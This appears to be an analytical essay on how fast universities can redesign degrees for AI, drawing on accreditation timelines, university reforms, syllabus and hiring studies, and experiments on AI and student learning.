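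A new American degree typically needs approval from the department, a college committee, the faculty senate and the trustees. Public universities often need approval from a state or system-wide board too. The process commonly takes one to two years from proposal to first intake, and can take longer if the university has to recruit staff or build laboratories. Conzelmann and colleagues excluded programmes that opened or closed during their study period, partly because the process is so slow that they expected few of them.

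In accreditation, an outside body separately checks whether an institution or programme meets set standards. American institutional accreditors usually conduct full reviews every eight to ten years. ABET, which accredits engineering and computing programmes, normally conducts them every six years, and a full accreditation in Portugal also lasts six years. If reviews are spread evenly, only about half of the programmes on a six-year cycle came up for review in the three years after ChatGPT's release.

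Universities can change programmes during the six years between accreditation reviews. Accreditation restricts some subjects more than others. A nursing school must provide the clinical hours that regulators require, while a history department can usually redesign its degree without a professional body's approval. Accreditation can also speed up change, because a review forces a department to look at the whole degree instead of one course at a time.

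### Reforms announced and reforms delivered

Ohio State University announced in June 2025 that every undergraduate, starting with the class of 2029, would learn to use AI in their own field. It could begin that autumn because it added the first material to a seminar and workshops that new students already attended. Teaching AI within each major is harder, and most of that teaching comes later in the degree. The first of these students are now in their second year, so no student can have completed the whole programme yet.

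Purdue University's trustees approved a graduation requirement in December 2025 for students entering from autumn 2026. These students must show that they can work with AI, and each discipline sets its own standard. Purdue took about nine months to go from approval to first intake, much less than a new degree normally takes. But setting a requirement is quicker than building the courses that help students meet it, and most of the first class it covers will graduate in 2030.

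The University of Surrey, in England, announced that every degree would include AI modules from September 2026. Most English bachelor's degrees take three years, so the first students to start under this plan should graduate in 2029. An added module is easier to verify than a promise of AI fluency because it appears in the degree programme, but the other modules may stay the same.

San Francisco Bay University has already delivered its AI assignments in general education, which leaves open how much has changed within majors.

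Researchers could find out whether any of these reforms has reached students by comparing syllabi for the same third-year courses before and after, and by checking whether the exams test the new material. If a lecturer adds a week on AI but keeps the same exam, students have little reason to take that week seriously.

### What a student admitted in 2026 will learn

A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2022 chose a university before ChatGPT existed and graduated when AI agents could already do long software tasks. A student who started in autumn 2026 will graduate around 2030. The length of tasks AI agents can complete has recently doubled about every four months, so a department planning that student's final-year courses in 2026 cannot base them on what the tools will do by then.

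It doesn't need to, because it can still change that course in 2029. At this stage, it has to get the structure of the degree right: the subjects students must take, the order they take them in and the staff it hires to teach them. The table shows how soon different changes could reach graduates if an American university decided on them in January 2027 and a new degree took 18 months to approve.

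| Change | Earliest teaching | First graduating class affected |
|---|---|---|
| New assignments in a final-year course | Spring 2027 | 2027 |
| New optional course for final-year students | Autumn 2027 | 2028 |
| New requirement for entering students | Autumn 2027 | 2031 |
| New four-year degree | Autumn 2028 | 2032 |

Universities usually apply new graduation requirements only to new students, because changing the rules for students halfway through would be unfair. Even a requirement approved quickly can therefore take four years to affect a graduating class, while a new assignment can affect one within months.

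Within a year, a university can change its exams, its rules on AI use, its reading lists and assignments, and some optional courses. It can also hire temporary teachers and enlarge classes in subjects that need little equipment. It will struggle to change the expertise of its permanent staff, the number of clinical places, or a sequence of required courses that build on each other.

Particular AI tools are better taught late in a degree, in courses that teachers can rewrite each year. Ohio State began teaching them in the first year, which makes sense if the aim is to help students use AI in their coursework. But what students learn then about specific tools will be three years old when they look for work. The early years are better suited to material that changes slowly, such as statistics or the principles of accounting, provided that students still need it to judge what AI produces.

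## Whether a changed curriculum helps graduates

Few students have yet finished a degree redesigned for AI, so nobody knows whether such degrees lead to better work. The closest evidence comes from universities in Texas, where students who happened to get more up-to-date courses later earned more.

### What newer courses did for students in Texas

For *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, Biasi and Ma linked 459,415 syllabi from seven public universities to students' records and later earnings. They measured how close each course was to recent research, using much the same method as in their earlier work on syllabi.

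Students who choose courses with newer material may be more ambitious to start with. Biasi and Ma avoid much of this problem because students registering for a course can see the previous term's syllabus but not the new one. Suppose two courses had equally dated syllabi last term, and one teacher updates hers before the new term starts. Her students did not choose the newer material, so if they later do better than students in the other course, the material is a likely reason.

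The full analysis applies this idea to all of a student's courses. It compares students who entered the same programme in the same year, and adjusts for how current the earlier syllabi of their courses were. It also adjusts for differences between teachers, because students might guess that a new teacher will change a course. Without the adjustment for earlier syllabi, the estimated effect on earnings was about a third larger, so students with better prospects do seem to choose courses with more current content.

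The table gives estimates from the October 2025 draft, which used slightly more syllabi.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of courses one standard deviation closer to recent research |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 77% | +2.8 percentage points |
| Undergraduates who go on to graduate school in Texas | 15% | +1.6 percentage points |
| Earnings 1–3 years after expected graduation | About $60,000 a year | +3.4% |
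| Earnings 4–6 years after expected graduation | About $79,000 a year | +7.1% |

These are large effects, but one standard deviation is also a large change. It equals 5.7 points on the measure, averaged over all of a student's courses, whereas a new teacher typically changes a course's score by about 0.1 points. If the effect is proportional, giving every course a new teacher would raise later earnings by around 0.1%, or $100 a year. The draft also equates one standard deviation with rewriting 27% of a typical syllabus in one place and 63% in another. It is therefore stronger evidence that course content matters than it is of how much a particular revision would help.

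Updates are also not quite random, because a teacher who rewrites a course may put more effort into teaching it that term, and the analysis adjusts only for the teacher's usual quality. The earnings records cover only Texas, and students with newer courses were about 15% more likely never to appear in them. If those students left for better jobs elsewhere, the study understates the benefit.

Graduates of the same programme earned more if their courses were newer. This is some evidence against the view that degrees mostly signal ability, because employers see an applicant's university and subject but rarely the syllabi. Signalling could still explain part of the gain, because students with newer courses were also more likely to finish their degrees. The study counts a course as newer if it is closer to academic research, and its syllabi run only to 2022, so it does not test the effect of adding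 AI to a course.

### Which students gained

In the 2025 draft, newer courses lowered the graduation rate by 1.3 points among the fifth of students with the lowest admission test scores and raised it by 2.9 points in the middle fifth. The largest rise, 3.7 points, was among students without scores, most of whom had transferred from two-year colleges.

Earnings four to six years after graduation rose by 13% for students whose families earned more than $80,000 and by 7% for those whose families earned under $20,000, with no clear rise for students in between. Business students gained most, at 13%, while social science students had no clear gain. The 2025 draft of the study found the largest increase in graduate school attendance among low-income students, but the 2026 version finds larger increases among students with better preparation and more family resources.

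If universities update their courses unevenly, graduates' earnings could become more unequal. Biasi and Ma (2022), in *Frontier Knowledge in Higher Education*, found that universities with more advantaged students already offer courses closer to recent research.

### Courses in work that AI can do

Up-to-date courses may still teach tasks that AI can do. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* also examined whether teaching such tasks hurts graduates. It compared the learning objectives in 3 million syllabi with O\*NET tasks, giving more weight to tasks exposed to AI, and matched the results to about 1.26 million LinkedIn profiles by university, subject and graduation year.

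Graduates who had taken more of this coursework found their first jobs slightly faster after ChatGPT's release. Compared with the period before the release, one standard deviation more of exposed coursework was associated with a job search 0.024 standard deviations shorter. This difference is less than two weeks, because the study includes only searches of up to three years and the standard deviation therefore cannot exceed 18 months.

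The paper also reports a benefit for first pay in highly exposed jobs, but its coefficients show a smaller penalty rather than a premium. In jobs one standard deviation more exposed than average, one standard deviation more of exposed coursework was associated with pay 0.020 standard deviations lower before the release and 0.005 lower after it. The pay figures are model estimates based on details such as job title, employer and location.

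The additional benefit for search time in highly exposed jobs depends on how graduates are grouped. The main analysis puts graduates in the "after ChatGPT" group if their first job started after the release, so the May 2022 graduates in that group are the ones who searched longest. When the researchers grouped people by graduation year instead, exposed coursework was still associated with shorter searches in general, but the additional benefit in highly exposed jobs disappeared.

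The syllabi end in 2017, and the study assigns later graduates the courses their programme taught in 2014–17. Students also chose their own programmes, so those who took more writing or coding may have differed in other ways. The study is modest evidence against dropping writing and coding on the grounds that AI can do them. It provides no evidence for adding AI to courses, because the syllabi predate ChatGPT.

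### Whether employers prefer applicants with AI skills

Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, tested employers' reactions more directly by sending 1,185 applications to British vacancies and adding advanced AI qualifications to a random selection of them. The qualifications made no significant difference overall.

Firpo and colleagues did find some gains in marketing and engineering. *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, reports that 24% of marketing applications with AI qualifications drew a positive response, compared with 12% of those without. In engineering, the figures were 20% and 8%. But the experiment covered six kinds of job and two definitions of a response, and with twelve independent comparisons there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. The applications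 also date from 2021, before most employers had reason to care about AI skills.

Drydakis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects*, tested an actual university module and found a much larger effect. Economics students in England had taken either an AI in business module or an ordinary business module. From August to December 2022, one student from each module applied to the same firms. The man who had taken the AI module got interviews at 54% of the firms he applied to, compared with 28% for the man who had taken the ordinary one. For the two women, the rates were 50% and 32%.

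Only those four students took part. They applied to 1,338 firms, but applying to many firms does not correct for a difference between two students or their cover letters, because the same difference affects the results at every firm. In a pilot, 85 managers rated the two kinds of application about equally, so any such difference was probably small. The finding still needs to be repeated with many more students.

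Recruiters now seem to value AI skills, at least in hypothetical choices. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), Stephany, Teutloff and Leone asked 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the US, to choose between pairs of invented CVs. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. The effect was strongest for software engineers and weakest for graphic designers. Recruiters who often used AI favoured AI skills more. Microsoft, which sells AI products, funded the research.

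German employers also value these skills, but they value social and occupational skills far more. In *The Value of Prompting Skills*, Fleck, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked decision-makers at 992 firms to choose between applicants with different skills and salary expectations. Being good at writing instructions for AI raised an applicant's chance of being chosen by 4%, and by 9% at large firms and at firms that used AI or planned to. The average firm would pay 2% more for this skill, or €1,000 a year for a skilled worker earning €50,000. High social skills were worth up to €7,500, and gaps in occupational skills cost an applicant up to €7,000.

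Fleck and colleagues also found that skill with AI did not make up for those gaps. Their applicants had vocational training and five years' experience, so new graduates might fare differently. Still, the two experiments are consistent if employers mainly use AI skills to choose between otherwise similar candidates. That favours teaching AI within a subject over cutting part of the subject to make room for it.

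### What a short AI certificate adds

In Stephany and colleagues' study, some of the invented candidates only claimed to have AI skills, while others had a short certificate from a university, a technology company or LinkedIn. For candidates with no disadvantage in age or education, a certificate helped little more than the claim alone. Candidates with company certificates won 62% of comparisons and those with university certificates won 61%, but the differences from candidates who only claimed the skills were within the margin of error.

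The researchers report an exception for office assistants with less formal education, for whom a university certificate seemed to work better than simply claiming the skill. The coefficients are 1.02 for the certificate and 0.93 for the claim, each with a standard error of 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the same group, company and LinkedIn certificates did worse than the claim alone.

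A student who already uses AI well may therefore gain little from paying for a certificate, at least when recruiters are reading CVs. The experiment used invented candidates, so it cannot show whether a certificate course teaches anything useful. A student who learns from the course might do better at interview or in the job.

### Whether studying with AI weakens what students learn

Universities could give students AI skills to put on a CV while weakening the knowledge they need to use AI well. Peterson's model gave reason for a similar concern about persistence. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and learning, in which nearly a thousand students at a Turkish secondary school received different kinds of help with mathematics practice.

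Some students used a standard GPT-4 chatbot, others used a version prompted to give hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

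The hints prevented most of the harm, but students who received them learned no more than those with only books and notes, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. A university that judged a course by its coursework marks would have considered both chatbots successful. Students with the standard chatbot also didn't realize they had learned less.

The experiment used a 2023 model that often made mistakes in mathematics, and each class had only a few sessions with it. A more accurate model might teach better, but it would also make copying answers more tempting.

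Shen and Tamkin's experiment is closer to what a computing degree teaches. Software engineers who learned with AI did worse on a later quiz, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Relying on AI while learning seems to especially weaken this skill, which matters for courses that aim to teach students to check AI's work. However, the participants could already program, and the experiment lasted only about an hour.

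Few studies of AI and learning test cause and effect. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reported on a Stanford review that found only 52 of 1,686 papers did. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently. Education Week mainly covers schools, and results from school pupils may not apply to adults studying for a degree.

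The experiments support testing students without AI on whatever they will later need to check. But adults in Contractor and Reyes's trial learned more with AI, so the results do not justify keeping it out of courses altogether.

### When one graduate's gain is another's loss

The CV experiment shows how AI skills can help individual graduates without helping graduates as a group, because recruiters had to choose one candidate from each pair. If a candidate with AI skills is chosen over one without them 62% of the time, and equally skilled candidates have an even chance, then a graduate with AI skills has only a 50% chance against another who has them too.

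| Share of applicants with AI skills | Chance of an interview with them | Chance without them | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 49% | 50% |
| 50% | 56% | 44% | 50% |
| 90% | 51% | 39% | 50% |

In every row, learning to use AI raises an applicant's chance of an interview by 12 percentage points, so each applicant has a reason to learn. The average chance stays the same because there is only one interview for each pair of applicants. Once nearly everyone has the skill, those who have it are barely better off than when nobody did, and those without it are much worse off. A survey of graduates in the last row would still find that those with AI skills were more likely to get interviews.

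Real employers can hire both candidates, and may do so if AI skills make graduates more productive. German firms would pay 2% more for good prompting, which suggests that employers expect some extra output, though not much.

The Texas results probably include both gains for the whole group and gains for some students at others' expense. Higher graduation rates are a gain for the group, because one student's graduation does not stop another's. Higher earnings may not be, because the study compares students in the same programme, who often apply for the same jobs. Some of those who earned more may have taken jobs their classmates would otherwise have got.

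A French trial shows how large this problem can be. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a scheme that helped young, educated jobseekers find work. Across 235 local labour markets, they randomly varied the share of jobseekers who could join, from none to all. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those not offered it. But the gains faded, and they came partly from displacing jobseekers outside the scheme, especially where jobs were scarce. Overall, the scheme seems to have had very little benefit. A curriculum could do better, because a good course might make people more productive in a way that job-search help does not.

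### How to test an AI curriculum

Students got places on Drydakis's module on a first-come, first-served basis, so those who got in may have been the keenest. The module would have been a much better test if the university had drawn lots for the places and followed everyone who applied, because chance alone would then have decided which applicants got in.

A full trial should randomly assign students on the same degree to one of three versions of their courses. One group would take the existing courses. A second would learn to use AI on their subject's tasks and check its results. A third would take the existing courses but could use AI in coursework. Without this third group, researchers could not separate the benefit of the new content from the effect of studying with AI. All the students would take the same exams, some with AI and some without, and researchers would follow them into work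 through employment records.

The trial would have to be large. If 70% of graduates normally find graduate-level work within a year, researchers would need about 1,250 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. Detecting a rise to 72% would take about 8,000 per group. Few universities have that many students in one subject, so several would have to run the trial together. They could also vary by region the share of students who get the new courses, as in the French trial, to find out whether other graduates lose jobs to them.

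Such a trial would also be slow. Students who entered in autumn 2027 would mostly graduate in 2031, and the earnings effect in Texas doubled between the first three years after graduation and the next three, so results on pay might not arrive until the mid-2030s. By then, the AI tools students had learned in class would be long out of date. Exam results would come within a year or two and could show whether students were getting better at checking AI's work.

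Cao (2026), in *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, registered an experiment that was due to run from February to August 2026 and measures how often employers respond to invented job applicants. It would give an answer sooner, but to a narrower question. Like the earlier experiments, it concerns what employers want, not what courses teach.

Researchers could also repeat the Texas study with courses that added AI after students had signed up, but they would need to start saving syllabi now. When Biasi and Ma asked Texas public universities for old syllabi that were not online, most could not supply them, because state law requires universities to keep them for only two years. Syllabi from many of the first courses to change after ChatGPT's release may already be lost.

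Portugal offers another natural experiment. Programmes there have an accreditation review every six years, and whether a review fell in 2023 or 2026 is largely an accident of when the previous one took place. Researchers could compare graduates of programmes with early and late reviews, but they would need a lot of data. Even in engineering, re-accreditation after ChatGPT made programmes only about 11 percentage points more likely to include an AI course. If such a course raised graduates' employment by five percentage points, employment would differ by only about half a point between the two groups.
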